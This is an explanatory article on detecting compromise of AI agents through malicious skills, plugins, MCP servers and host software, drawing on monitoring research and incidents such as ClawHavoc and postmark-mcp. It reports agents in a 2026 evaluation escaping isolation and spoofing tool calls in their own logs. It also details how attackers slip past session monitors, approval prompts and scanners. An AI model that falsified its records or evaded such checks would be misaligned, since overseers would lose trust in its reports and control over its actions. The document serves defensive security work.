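# Detecting compromise of AI agents in their plugins, SDKs and host systems

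## What an agent's monitor sees and what it must trust

An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act, for example by reading files, running commands or sending messages. A person gives the agent a task. The model picks an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next action, until the task ends. To find out whether an agent has done harm, people usually start with the session record, a log of the agent's prompts, model replies, declared tool calls and returned results. A session monitor is a program, model or person that judges an agent from that record.

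Session monitors work well for harm that passes through the model but poorly for other harm. An attacker who controls software around or beneath the model can act without appearing in the session record, or can add false entries to it. One way to gain that control is a supply-chain attack, which reaches the victim through a trusted component or supplier, such as a plugin update or a widely used code library. What a monitor can catch therefore depends on where it looks and which components supply its evidence.

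### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user attaches a file, names a colleague and types "send this report by email".

A model's output goes first to the harness, the software that builds the model's context, runs its tool calls and enforces permissions. Claude Code and Codex CLI are harnesses. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides a harness into eight components: planning, context and memory, tool interfaces, standing instructions, sandboxing, permissions, verification and record-keeping, and the runtime that handles retries and timeouts. The harness therefore keeps the records of its own work.

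The harness may run lifecycle hooks before the model receives anything. A lifecycle hook is a setting that makes the harness run a command when an event occurs, without asking the model. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* gives two examples of such events: when a user submits a prompt and when a file is about to be written. The command runs on the user's machine with the user's permissions.

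The harness then assembles the context from the user's words, any standing instructions, and lists of tools and skills. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that tells an agent how to do a task. Skills often come in a plugin, an installable package that extends a harness with skills, hooks, tools or settings. Installing one plugin can therefore add both text that the model reads and commands that it never reads.

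The model, which usually runs on its provider's servers, replies with a tool call, a request to use the email tool with a given recipient, subject and attachment. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, may ask the user to approve it, may run another hook, and then passes it on. In many set-ups the call goes to an MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, locally or over a network. The MCP server contacts the mail provider and presents a token that carries a delegated permission, meaning authority that the user granted earlier to an agent or application and that its holder can present later. The provider accepts the message, the MCP server returns a line of text such as "sent", and the model tells the user that the report has been sent.

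Developers who build their own agent often start from an SDK (software development kit), a library that runs inside the agent's process. Everything described so far, except the remote services, is on the host, which is the machine and operating system that run the harness. The kernel, the core of the operating system, opens files, starts processes and carries network traffic. The firmware, processor and memory sit beneath it.

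### Where the session record sits

Claude Code keeps its session record in a file under the user's own `.claude/projects` folder, according to Anthropic's reference documentation for hooks. The harness passes the file's path to each hook in its input. Hooks run with the user's permissions, so ordinary file permissions would not normally stop a hook, or any other program the user starts, from editing the record.

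In the email example, an attacker could evade or falsify the session record in a different way through each component. The record holds the call that the harness passed to the MCP server and the text that the server sent back. If the server added a second recipient before sending the email, the record would not show it. A hook could copy the report to another machine, and whether the record shows any sign of this depends only on what the harness logs. An SDK shares memory with the agent, so malicious code in the SDK could change the message after the logging code has run. A thief with a copy of the token could send mail from another country with no session open. A compromised harness could write any entries the attacker chose, and a compromised kernel could alter the record after an uncompromised harness had written it.

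Agents have already produced false entries in practice, without an outside attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation bypassed their isolation and compromised outside systems. An independent investigation, summarised by Gertler and colleagues, found that the agents had shared techniques for spoofing tool calls, so that the recorded commands differed from the ones that ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained spoofed passages, all small in scale. The investigators also saw attempts to alter earlier entries, but did not establish that any had succeeded within the period they studied.

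### Compromise, prompt injection and misbehaviour

Three different things can send the report to the wrong person, and a session monitor stands in a different position towards each.

The first is prompt injection. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) describes its indirect form, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that a tool returns, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. The report might contain an instruction in white text to send a copy to an outside address. If the model follows it, the address appears in a declared tool call, where a monitor can find it.

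A model can also misbehave on its own and choose the outside address without any such line in the file. Its stated reasons may mislead, but the declared call still contains the address, which is evidence of the act.

When the compromise is beneath the agent, the model may receive untampered context and write exactly the right call, while another component does the harm, for example by sending a report to a stranger. A monitor that reads the session carefully will then correctly conclude that the model behaved well, even though the attack succeeded.

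*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) divides an agent into seven layers, each with its own trust boundary. Indirect prompt injection falls in the tool-execution layer, where the remedies include output filtering, sandboxing and confirmation of actions. Supply-chain compromise falls in the ecosystem layer, where the remedies are code signing, checks on where components came from, and inventories of an agent's components. A team that treats both as "untrusted input" is likely to choose the wrong control for one of them.

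Real attacks mix these routes. A malicious skill arrives as a supply-chain attack and then acts as a prompt injection, because its text enters the model's context. The OpenAI agents of July 2026 were misbehaving models that interfered with their own records. For detection, the label matters less than whether the harmful act passed through a declared tool call and whether the component that recorded the call did so accurately.

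### Five vantage points

A monitor can observe an agent from five vantage points: the session record, the component files, the operating system, the network or remote service, and the hardware.

Checking component files means inspecting the code, instructions and settings the agent runs from, or detecting changes to them. Claude Code has a limited form of this check. Anthropic's hooks guide describes an event that fires when another process modifies a settings or skills file during a session, and a hook on that event can log or block the change. The guide's example defines the hook in the user's settings file, which is one of the files the hook monitors. Edits made while no session is running would not trigger it.

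The operating system records processes, files and connections whether or not the harness reports them. On Linux, a monitor can collect these events through eBPF, which runs small verified programs in the kernel. The events reveal little about why a process acted. A process that opens a file and then connects to an address could be carrying out the user's request or stealing data. This difference between what low-level events show and what the agent was asked to do is called the semantic gap.

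Hardware can support remote attestation, in which it signs a report of which code was loaded on a machine and someone elsewhere checks the report. Attestation often accompanies a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that the host's operating system should be unable to read or alter.

For "send this report by email", the five compare as follows.

| Vantage point | What it can record | What it cannot record |
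|---|---|---|
| Session record | The user's words, the model's reply, the declared recipient and attachment, the returned text "sent" | What the MCP server did with the call, hook commands that the harness does not log, use of the token outside the session |
| Component files | The code and settings of the harness, plugins, skills and local MCP server, and changes to them | Whether a piece of code ran, what it did with this report, the code of a remote MCP server |
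| Operating system | Which processes started, which files they opened, which addresses they contacted, hooks and local servers included | What the user wanted, what a remote server did, anything that a compromised kernel hides |
| Network or remote service | Connections leaving the host and, at the mail provider, the actual recipients and the token behind the message | Which prompt or component caused the message, purely local changes and, from the network alone, the content of encrypted traffic |
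| Hardware | A signed measurement of the code that the machine loaded | Whether that code is harmless, and which recipient it chose |

In this example, only the mail provider has a direct record of who received the report. Its log cannot show that the second recipient was unwanted, since people often copy colleagues into messages. The session record contains the recipient the model declared. Comparing the two reveals a mismatch to investigate, which neither record shows alone.

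### The trusted computing base and the reference monitor

Each row of the table depends on a trusted computing base, the set of components that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. The glossary entry *trusted computing base (TCB)* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines the term by protection mechanisms, including hardware, firmware and software. Calling a component "trusted" means that its failure would break the claim, not that the component is reliable.

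The size of the trusted computing base depends on the claim. Using the session record to show that "the model asked for one recipient" requires trusting the harness, the other code in its process, any hooks and other programs that can write to the record, and the kernel and machine. Showing that "only one person received the report" requires trusting all of these and the MCP server, unless the evidence comes from the mail provider.

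*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives the classic account of how to keep such a base under control. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and a panel of specialists considered what would happen if one of them were hostile and could write programs. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what that user or program may do. The list is like a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

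Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism. First, it must be tamper-proof, because a check is useless if an attacker can alter it. Second, it must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must also meet the other two requirements. Third, it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can justifiably say it works in all cases.

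The study applied these requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of sorts. But user programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and several penetration exercises had already broken it.

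An agent's permission check covers only the tool calls that the model declares. Hook commands and code inside an SDK bypass it because they make no declared calls. Under Anderson's rule, every hook and library that bypasses the check becomes part of the security apparatus and needs the same scrutiny as the check itself. The permission rules are often stored in files that the user's other programs can edit. The harness that applies them is also large, since it contains a plugin loader, a network client and many libraries.

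Operating-system sandboxes come closer. Gertler and colleagues list the sandboxes Claude Code uses to confine shell commands on Linux and macOS. They treat sandboxing and permissions as separate components because each can fail without the other. A well-confined process can still destroy files inside its permitted area, and a cautious approval rule cannot stop a process that has escaped the sandbox. They also tell anyone documenting a harness to record the boundaries for file tools and remote services separately from the shell sandbox, which applies the "always invoked" requirement to agents.

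Even a perfect reference monitor would not block the second recipient in the email case. The MCP server has permission to contact the mail provider, and the message to the second recipient uses the same connection and the same valid token, so nothing in a table of allowed references forbids it. Anderson's panel also stated that it assumed correct identification of users, physical security, protected communications, and hardware that works properly.

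### Why one layer cannot vouch for the next

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) shows how badly inspecting components before trusting them can fail. The lecture is about the C compiler, which turns human-readable source code into the binary that a machine runs. The compiler was itself written in C, so an older version compiled each new one.

Thompson built the attack in two steps. First he changed the compiler so that it recognised the source of the Unix login program and compiled it to accept a secret password as well as the real one. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both changes into the compiled result. He compiled this version once, installed the binary as the official compiler, and deleted the changes from the source. From then on, compiling the clean source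 produced a corrupted compiler, which in turn produced a corrupted login program, though neither program's source contained any trace of the attack.

Ken Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects a person who runs untrusted code. He used a compiler as his example, but said that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode would also have worked, and that attacks at lower levels are harder to detect.

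Thompson's argument is narrower than people often assume. His changes were invisible in the source but present in the binary, where someone using tools from elsewhere could have found them. Twelve years earlier, Anderson's panel had asked for something similar, requiring compilers to be either certified free of trap-doors or subject to independent checks on their output. Inspection can therefore work if it reaches the layer that contains the change and does not depend on the layer under suspicion.

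Each check on an agent likewise depends on something it does not verify. Finding nothing wrong in a plugin's public source code does not show that the installed package came from that source. A matching package fingerprint is good evidence only if the harness that computed it has not been compromised, and an operating-system log that shows nothing suspicious is only as reliable as the kernel that supplied it. No check rules out compromise, but each one helps by forcing the attacker to work at a lower layer, which is often harder to reach.

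Chu states the idea as a proposition. Let a detector's output depend only on data from layer *i*, and let an attack change data only in layer *j*. If the two layers share no data, then the detector's input is the same with the attack as without it:

Pr(alarm | attack) = Pr(alarm | no attack)

The detection rate equals the false-alarm rate, so the detector does no better than chance. The proposition follows almost directly from its premises. It is harder to determine whether an actual attack stays inside one layer. A malicious MCP server that secretly adds a recipient after receiving the call stays inside one layer. A server that hides instructions in its tool descriptions does not, because those descriptions enter the model's context, where a session monitor can read them. In Chu's table of layers, the governance layer, which holds audit logs, depends on the assumption that the logs faithfully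 reflect what the agent intended.

### What current monitors assume

Researchers who build agent monitors generally know what the monitor must trust and state it as an assumption in their threat model, the part of a security paper that defines what the attacker can and cannot do. Two recent monitors and one benchmark show how far such assumptions can be relied on.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a two-stage audit of session records. Rules that need little computation pick out suspicious pending actions, then a language model checks each of those against the preceding record and can block it. The test set was 149 runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them unsafe. A model that audited every action flagged 81.5% of the unsafe runs and 11.8% of the safe ones. The two-stage version flagged 72.8% of the unsafe runs and 5.9%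 of the safe ones, and used less than a third as many tokens. Fourteen of its 59 correct alarms were raised only because the model provider's safety system refused the audit request, which the researchers counted as an alarm. Without those, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%.

All these rates depend on the assumption that the records are true. Zhang and colleagues put tampering out of scope and assume that attackers cannot delete or modify recorded events or falsify their origin. To support this assumption, their design keeps the log in an isolated environment where agents can add entries but cannot read or change old ones. An agent that does harm therefore cannot alter the record afterward, and the researchers can study how well a model judges evidence without also having to protect that evidence from tampering.

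The isolated log protects events only after they are written, so it will preserve a false event emitted by a compromised harness or SDK. Gertler and colleagues also object that protected storage in general cannot establish that every event was captured or that a recorded action matches the one that ran. They would record changes where they take effect and compare them with an independent observation of the system. Records can also lack necessary detail without any attacker. In two of the unsafe runs that the two-stage version missed, the benchmark had logged a browser click by element number, without the button's text, so the rules could not identify what the agent had clicked. In another missed run, the rules had passed over a dependency upgrade, which can bring a compromised library onto a machine.

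Rassul and Rashid's AgentShield plants decoy tools and fake credentials, which normal tasks don't require, in the agent's tool interface. It also checks the values in each tool call against a list of approved ones, such as permitted email domains. It caught 117 of 129 successful injections on GPT-4o-mini and all 125 on GPT-5-mini, with no false alarms in 485 ordinary runs, and adds less than 50 milliseconds per call.

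AgentShield assumes an attacker who can hide instructions in anything the agent reads, but cannot change the system prompt, the user's task or the agent's code. These limits make the traps informative, because if the agent's code is sound, the call that AgentShield checks is the call that runs. In the email example, AgentShield would flag an injected recipient at an unapproved domain. But it would pass the legitimate call, and a compromised MCP server could add the same recipient after the check. An attacker inside the agent's process could remove the traps.

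*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the supply chain. Its benchmark has 128 cases, 22 of which concern installing, updating and authorising skills and plugins, and its attacker may supply an untrusted extension. Attack success rates ranged from 12.6% to 80.9% across 14 pairings of model and harness. Recognising the danger did not always prevent the attack. The model GLM-5.2, in the OpenClaw harness, identified a concrete risk in 92.2% of runs but still carried out the attacker's aim in 54.7%. The evaluator had more information than a session monitor does, because it received state changes and network observations along with the transcript.

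Yet the harm in HarnessRisk must come about through the agent being evaluated. The attacker cannot invoke trusted tools directly, alter protected state or execute external actions, and Bai and colleagues exclude attacks on the runtime and the infrastructure. These limits let them attribute each failure to a particular pairing of model and harness, as the benchmark is meant to do. The limits also exclude from the 128 cases any plugin whose own code emails the report without involving the model.

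## Malicious skills on ClawHub and skills.sh

A malicious skill often does its damage by instructing the agent, so the session record contains both the instruction and the action. This gives a session monitor more evidence than it has in most supply-chain attacks. Attackers used malicious skills at scale twice in 2026, first on ClawHub, the public skill registry for the agent OpenClaw, and then on skills.sh, a registry owned by the web-hosting company Vercel.

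### ClawHavoc

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It began as a weekend project in November 2025 and had 60,000 GitHub stars within four days of its final renaming on 29 January 2026 (Li, Shu and colleagues, *ASTELD*, 2026). To publish a skill on ClawHub, a user needed only a GitHub account at least a week old, according to *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by Antiy CERT, the emergency-response team of a Chinese antivirus company.

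The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January. On 31 January, seven attackers published 386 more, 354 of them from a single account. *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026), from the security company Koi, made the campaign public the next day. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov had audited every skill on ClawHub with the help of his own OpenClaw agent and found the campaign by reading the component files.

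Nearly all the skills tricked users into installing malware by presenting it as a required helper program. Their professional-looking documentation, which ran to 500–700 lines in Antiy CERT's samples, listed the program under "Prerequisites". Windows users had to download a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not open. Mac users had to paste a command into the terminal, which the attackers had encoded to make it hard to see that it fetched and ran a program from their server. On Macs that program was Atomic Stealer, rented malware that collects passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys for logging in to other machines.

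A few skills worked differently. Koi found two that contained a working search tool for the betting site Polymarket. About 180 lines into the code, one line gave the attacker remote control of the machine whenever the search ran. Another skill posed as a weather assistant and sent OpenClaw's credentials file to an outside address.

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, responded by adding a reporting feature that hides a skill once three different users report it. Antiy CERT called this necessary but far from sufficient, and asked for automated analysis and a dedicated response team.

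### Why the counts differ

Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub range from 341 to 1,184. The blockchain security firm SlowMist published a count between those two, and Crowdfund Insider covered its findings in *Regtech SlowMist Exposes Supply Chain Threats in ClawHub's AI Plugin Ecosystem*.

| Counter | Date | Malicious skills | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 1 February 2026 | 341 | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub; 335 of the 341 belonged to ClawHavoc |
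| Antiy CERT | 5 February 2026 | 1,184 | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository, from 12 accounts |
| SlowMist, in Crowdfund Insider | After Koi's audit | 472 | Skills that SlowMist's monitoring service warned clients about |
| Koi | 16 February 2026 | 824 | A registry that had grown to more than 10,700 skills |

These figures come from separate counts. Antiy had its total of 1,184 four days after Koi's disclosure, and eleven days later Koi's total was still only 824. Li and colleagues treat the figures as one growing number when they write that the total reached 1,184 as the investigation widened.

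Koi audited the skills on the registry, while Antiy also counted packages that ClawHub had already taken down. Those packages remain available in ClawHub's GitHub repository, which is effectively a backup of its database, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight*. SlowMist gives its figure without a denominator.

Copies inflate every total. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of Antiy's 1,184 packages. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gathered 703 malicious skills from public registries and sharing platforms, 81% of them from two accounts. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) later removed duplicates from those 703, leaving 193, and a manual check confirmed 148 as malicious. The other 45 were harmless, risky without ill intent, or impossible to classify.

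None of these figures is a count of victims. The closest is Antiy's total of 14,285 downloads for 60 malicious packages that were still online, but a download does not show that anyone ran the malware.

### The skills.sh campaign

The attacker on skills.sh was more patient. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign from commits and archived pages. On 2 July 2026 the attacker registered a web domain and a GitHub organisation with names close to those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied Paperclip's entire source code. By 5 July skills.sh was listing the copied skills, which were still harmless.

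On 11 July the attacker added the same setup document in seven places, with instructions for agents to download and run a program before installing Paperclip. The program searched more than 100 file locations for credentials. The skills had been gathering installs for six days, and the family reached eighth place on the registry's trending list the same day. Anyone who inspected the skills on 5 July would have approved text that the attacker later changed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and an attacker who hijacks a legitimate skill's repository can exploit it too.

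The attacker also hid the instruction in a setup document, where anyone who read only the main skill files would miss it. The main files described legitimate tasks and referred the agent to the setup document only when Paperclip needed installing. Splitting a skill this way is normal because it saves space in the model's context. Other skills in the family referred the agent to the main Paperclip skill, which referred it to the setup document, so a skill could lead to the malware without containing the command.

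By 2 August, the install counters for this family of skills totaled more than 1.7 million. Zenity Labs calculated the total by adding the counters of skills that referred to one another and had shared a repository. Because Vercel counts installs rather than users, and the total covers multiple skills, one person could account for many installs. Some installs also came before the skills turned malicious. The number of people who lost credentials is unknown.

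The same attacker uploaded two packages to PyPI, the main registry for Python code, where researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The malicious skills stayed up for three weeks. Zenity found them late on 1 August while running a large batch of skills in a test environment, where it recorded live credential theft. Vercel and GitHub removed them within twelve hours of Zenity's report, but this left installed copies on users' machines. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports Zenity's warning that users must delete these themselves.

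### What the session record would contain

Zenity recovered four triggers for the malware, and a session monitor would have had a good view of only one of them.

That one is the setup document. When an agent opens it, its text enters the record as a returned result, and the model then declares the shell command that fetches the program. The command turned off the check on the server's identity, ran whatever it downloaded and then deleted it. A competent monitor should flag that even without knowing about the campaign, and one that checks calls before the harness runs them could have stopped the theft. The record would not list the credential files, because the downloaded program ran as a separate process when it read them.

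The remaining triggers leave much less evidence. From 30 July, installing the copied Paperclip also started the malware, and the session record would contain only an ordinary install command. The Python packages stole credentials when an agent imported or ran them. The copied Paperclip server fetched the malware when it handled certain requests, such as one to list companies, whether or not an agent sent them.

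Sources on ClawHavoc disagree about who ran the commands. Antiy CERT describes users pasting them into a terminal by hand, and believes the campaign avoided downloads through OpenClaw. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that accepts the skill's prerequisite instructions as legitimate and follows them. The same instructions can work on a user or an agent. The agent's record contains the command if the agent ran it, but if the user pasted it, the record contains at most the skill's text and whatever the model said about it.

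A monitor can also miss harm that is fully recorded in the session. Unit 42 (2026), the threat-research group of Palo Alto Networks, found a skill called money-radar that offered advice on banks, brokers and crypto exchanges. On every use, it made the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's site and recommend them through links that paid the publisher a commission. Every step would appear in the session record and look like a product search. To flag the skill, a monitor would have to assess whether the user wanted advice from someone who earned a commission on the recommendations.

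No investigator of either campaign reports testing a session monitor on these skills. The way the attack works implies that such a monitor would have caught the setup document, but nobody has measured how often it would.

### Why code scanners miss instructions

Conventional scanners compare files with known malware or search code for dangerous patterns, but many ClawHavoc skills contained neither. One sample that Antiy analyzed contained a small data file and a document. The malware was hosted on another site, where the attackers could replace it without changing the skill.

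After the February reports, ClawHub added VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, and its own scanner, ClawScan. Unit 42 still found five unblocked malicious skills between February and May. One posed as an assistant for the trading site TradingView and used ClawHavoc's prerequisite trick almost unchanged, yet it held a "Pass" from ClawHub's automated audit until mid-May. Another put its malicious command at the top of a file and followed it with 22 MB of padding. Many scanners skip files that large, and VirusTotal returned a clean verdict.

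Better pattern lists would solve only part of the problem, because whether an instruction is harmful often depends on the skill's purpose. Yang and colleagues describe a skill that summarises spreadsheets and, as its last step, uploads the file to an outside address for "validation". The same instruction would be unremarkable in a backup skill. Guo and colleagues also built attacks that are split between a skill's text and a script. The agent follows the text to prepare a file, which the script then uses, and neither part need look malicious by itself.

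Guo and colleagues tested 12 detection tools on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills. They generated 3,214 of the malicious skills themselves, keeping only those that behaved harmfully when a real agent loaded them in a monitored sandbox. The strongest tool built for skills caught 98.4% of attacks placed in code but a far smaller share of those written as instructions. Testing only on skills found in the wild would have hidden this weakness, because a single campaign dominates that sample. VirusTotal's recall, the share of malicious skills it caught, varied by 66 percentage points depending on the skills tested, enough to move it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top.

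### How well skill scanners perform

In Yang and colleagues' comparison of six scanners, skill-vetter had the best overall result, missing 7.0% of malicious skills and flagging 6.3% of benign ones. No registry had deployed it. Their dataset table lists 886 malicious and 591 benign skills, which add up to 1,477, but their abstract gives a total of 1,147.

Skill-vetter is a skill that has a coding agent review another skill's source, files and permissions and check whether the permissions fit the stated purpose. The researchers ran it in Claude Code with Qwen3.6, allowed it to read and search files, and disabled web access and code execution. Cisco's skill-scanner, which combines fixed rules with a language model, was the best of the scanners that registries did use. It missed 4.9% of malicious skills but flagged 17.8% of benign ones.

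Even with its seemingly low error rates, Skill-vetter would raise many false alarms across a registry. Koi's figures of 16 February, 824 malicious skills among 10,700, provide a rough guide. Skill-vetter would catch about 770 of the malicious skills and wrongly flag about 620 others, so only a little more than half of the flagged skills would be malicious. If 1% of skills were malicious, false alarms would outnumber correct ones by nearly seven to one. The real error rates are probably higher, because Yang and colleagues excluded skills that were risky without ill intent or whose intent they could not determine, and a registry has to decide about those as well.

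Results also vary widely with the test set and the configuration, as two further tests of Cisco's scanner show. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested it on 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, and *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested it on skills from held-out sources.

| Test | Configuration of Cisco's scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Rules plus Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% |
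| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Without a language model | 91% | 55% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | With the small model Qwen3 8B | 85% | 67% |
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | Local behavioural analysis | 2.5% | 1.1% |

The papers also set different thresholds for an alarm, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but they do show that a buyer can infer very little from a scanner's name. Results for Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard also vary widely. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports F1 scores above 0.98 for it with the strongest models, on a benchmark released in the same paper. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. Yang and colleagues measured F1 scores of 0.79 with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4 on a set of skills found in the wild.

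Their manual review suggests that many of the errors were failures of judgement. False alarms often came from scanners that flagged access to credentials without checking whether the skill needed it. In some of the missed cases, the language model had identified the malicious instruction but then rated it as minor or dismissed it on review. Rewriting skill-vetter's prompts to address these errors raised its average F1 in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points.

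Scanners run on the same registry rarely agree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared VirusTotal, fixed rules and NVIDIA's SkillSpector on 67,453 skills. All three flagged the same skill in 0.69% of cases, and 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. *Context Matters* (2026) found that 33 of 27,111 skills on skills.sh were flagged by all five scanners. The scanners look for different things, so low agreement doesn't prove that they are wrong, but it leaves a registry without a simple rule for blocking skills. A scan at publication, however good, would have passed the Paperclip skills on 5 July.

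### A signed agent that stole browser passwords

Endpoint tools record processes and file activity on each machine to detect harm as it happens. In *How Malicious Plugins Transform AI Agents Into Insider Threats*, Chandran and Kavitha describe an anonymised case that the security company CyberProof investigated. They do not name the agent or say where the skill came from.

The agent was a mainstream, validly signed coding tool that the company had approved and installed on hundreds of devices. On the affected machine, it ran in a mode that executed shell scripts without prompting the user. A skill whose name suggested a routine approval workflow contained scripts that listed the running browsers, called the operating system's function for decrypting saved passwords, and read the browser's password database. Minutes later, the scripts repeated the sequence on a second browser.

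Checks on the programs raised no alarm because the agent, shell, Python interpreter and sandbox were all legitimate signed software. The malicious part was script text inside the skill. A signature identifies a program's publisher, and an allow-list records that the company accepts the program, but neither covers the scripts the program later runs.

An approved parent process can also mislead an analyst. Endpoint tools show which program started which, and a shell opened by an unknown program looks suspicious. Here, the same activity looks normal because coding agents routinely open shells and run Python. A rule that exempts everything the agent starts would have missed the theft, while a rule that alerts on every shell would overwhelm the security team with false alarms.

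Calls to the decryption function, direct reads of the password database, and changes to memory protection inside the Python process together exposed the theft. Chandran and Kavitha recommend watching for interpreters that descend from an agent process and access credential stores, since few coding tasks require this. Another of their rules flags a change in a skills folder followed within seven days by access to a browser's passwords.

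Their published rules need testing before anyone relies on them. The rule for password files matches events in which a program renames or modifies a file, but this theft worked by reading files. The rule also checks for the agent's name only in the shell's command line or its parent process, which in this incident was a sandbox program. They advise running the rules in report-only mode first and give no false-alarm rate.

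They consider human approval of each command the most effective immediate control. Approval would at least have interrupted this attack, though ClawHavoc's victims ran malicious commands by hand because the documentation looked professional.

The endpoint alert showed that a script descended from the agent had tried to access the passwords, but not whether the user, the skill or text injected from elsewhere had prompted the agent to run it. Chandran and Kavitha therefore tell investigators to collect the full prompt history and session logs as well.

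## The postmark-mcp connector that copied outgoing mail

Code inside an MCP server can do harm without the agent reading it, unlike a malicious skill's instructions, which the agent has to read. In September 2025, a package called postmark-mcp sent hidden copies of agents' emails to an outside address, while the session showed ordinary emails to the intended recipients.

Postmark delivers email for other companies' software. The postmark-mcp package was on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, and let an agent send email through its owner's Postmark account. It ran as an MCP server on the owner's machine.

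### Two days of clean versions

Koi, whose researchers exposed the package, says the attacker copied the code from Postmark's official GitHub repository and published it on npm under the same name. Postmark says it had no part in the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. The copied file still credited a Postmark employee as its author, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* distinguishes his genuine project from the malicious one.

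Koi and Postmark both describe an attacker who built trust over 15 clean versions and added the backdoor in version 1.0.16. The clean versions all came out within about two days, although Koi warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* dates version 1.0.0 to 15 September, and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates 1.0.16 to 17 September. A rule that trusted packages after a dozen releases would have let this one in, but a month's wait for new packages would have kept it out, because it was gone from npm by 25 September.

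Snyk compared version 1.0.15 with 1.0.18 and found one notable difference, a blind-copy field that sent mail to an address at the domain giftshop.club without the other recipients seeing it. The package had two tools for sending mail, and in the code Snyk published, only the ordinary one added the hidden recipient, not the one for sending from a template. Koi's statement that the package copied every email is therefore slightly too broad.

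Koi says its "risk engine", an automated system that looks for changes in how packages behave, flagged version 1.0.16, and its researchers then read the code. Koi sells this product and does not explain which rule flagged the package. When Koi contacted the developer, he deleted the package from npm without replying. Copies already installed kept working and copying mail. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, followed on 26 September.

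The number of victims is unknown, and neither Koi nor Postmark names a confirmed one. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News (2025) gave a total of 1,643. The two figures are compatible, since the package was available for only about ten days, but the total includes downloads of the clean versions. Koi estimated that the connector stole 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It assumed that a fifth of the weekly downloads were in active use, counted each as a separate organisation and guessed that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day.

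### What the session recorded and what the server did

Snyk published the full code of version 1.0.18, which makes it possible to follow one email from the agent's call to the reply.

| Step | In the session record | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definition | A tool called sendEmail, with fields for recipient, subject, text and a few options, but none for blind copies | The same definition |
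| Call | The recipient, subject and text that the model chose | A message with those values and the attacker's address as a blind copy |
| Delivery | Nothing | A request to Postmark, made with the owner's own token |
| Result | "Email sent successfully!", a message ID, the declared recipient and the subject | The same text, built from the original call and the ID that Postmark returned |

The model could not have specified a blind copy, because the tool had no field for one. The reply contained no false statement, since the email had gone to the declared recipient, but it omitted the other recipient.

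Suppose two agents send the same email, one through version 1.0.15 and the other through 1.0.18. The blind-copy line is the only relevant difference between the two programs, so the session records match except for the message ID, which Postmark assigns. Logging the version reported by the server would not distinguish them, because the code gives it as 1.0.0 in both. This is a real case of Chu's proposition, and a more capable model would do no better as the monitor.

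Human approval would have failed for the same reason. A user asked to confirm each email would have seen only the declared recipient and had no reason to refuse. The server's diagnostic messages also listed only the declared recipient and the subject. Another tool in the package fetched delivery totals from Postmark, but these did not identify recipients and also passed through the malicious server.

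### Where the extra recipient was visible

The installed code contained the attacker's address in plain text, so anyone who compared the new version with the previous one would have found it quickly. Software can make this comparison automatically. Reading Postmark's GitHub repository would not have helped, because the backdoor was only in the npm package. Postmark's documentation did not list the package, so a cautious user who checked the publisher could have rejected it at version 1.0.0, two days before it became dangerous.

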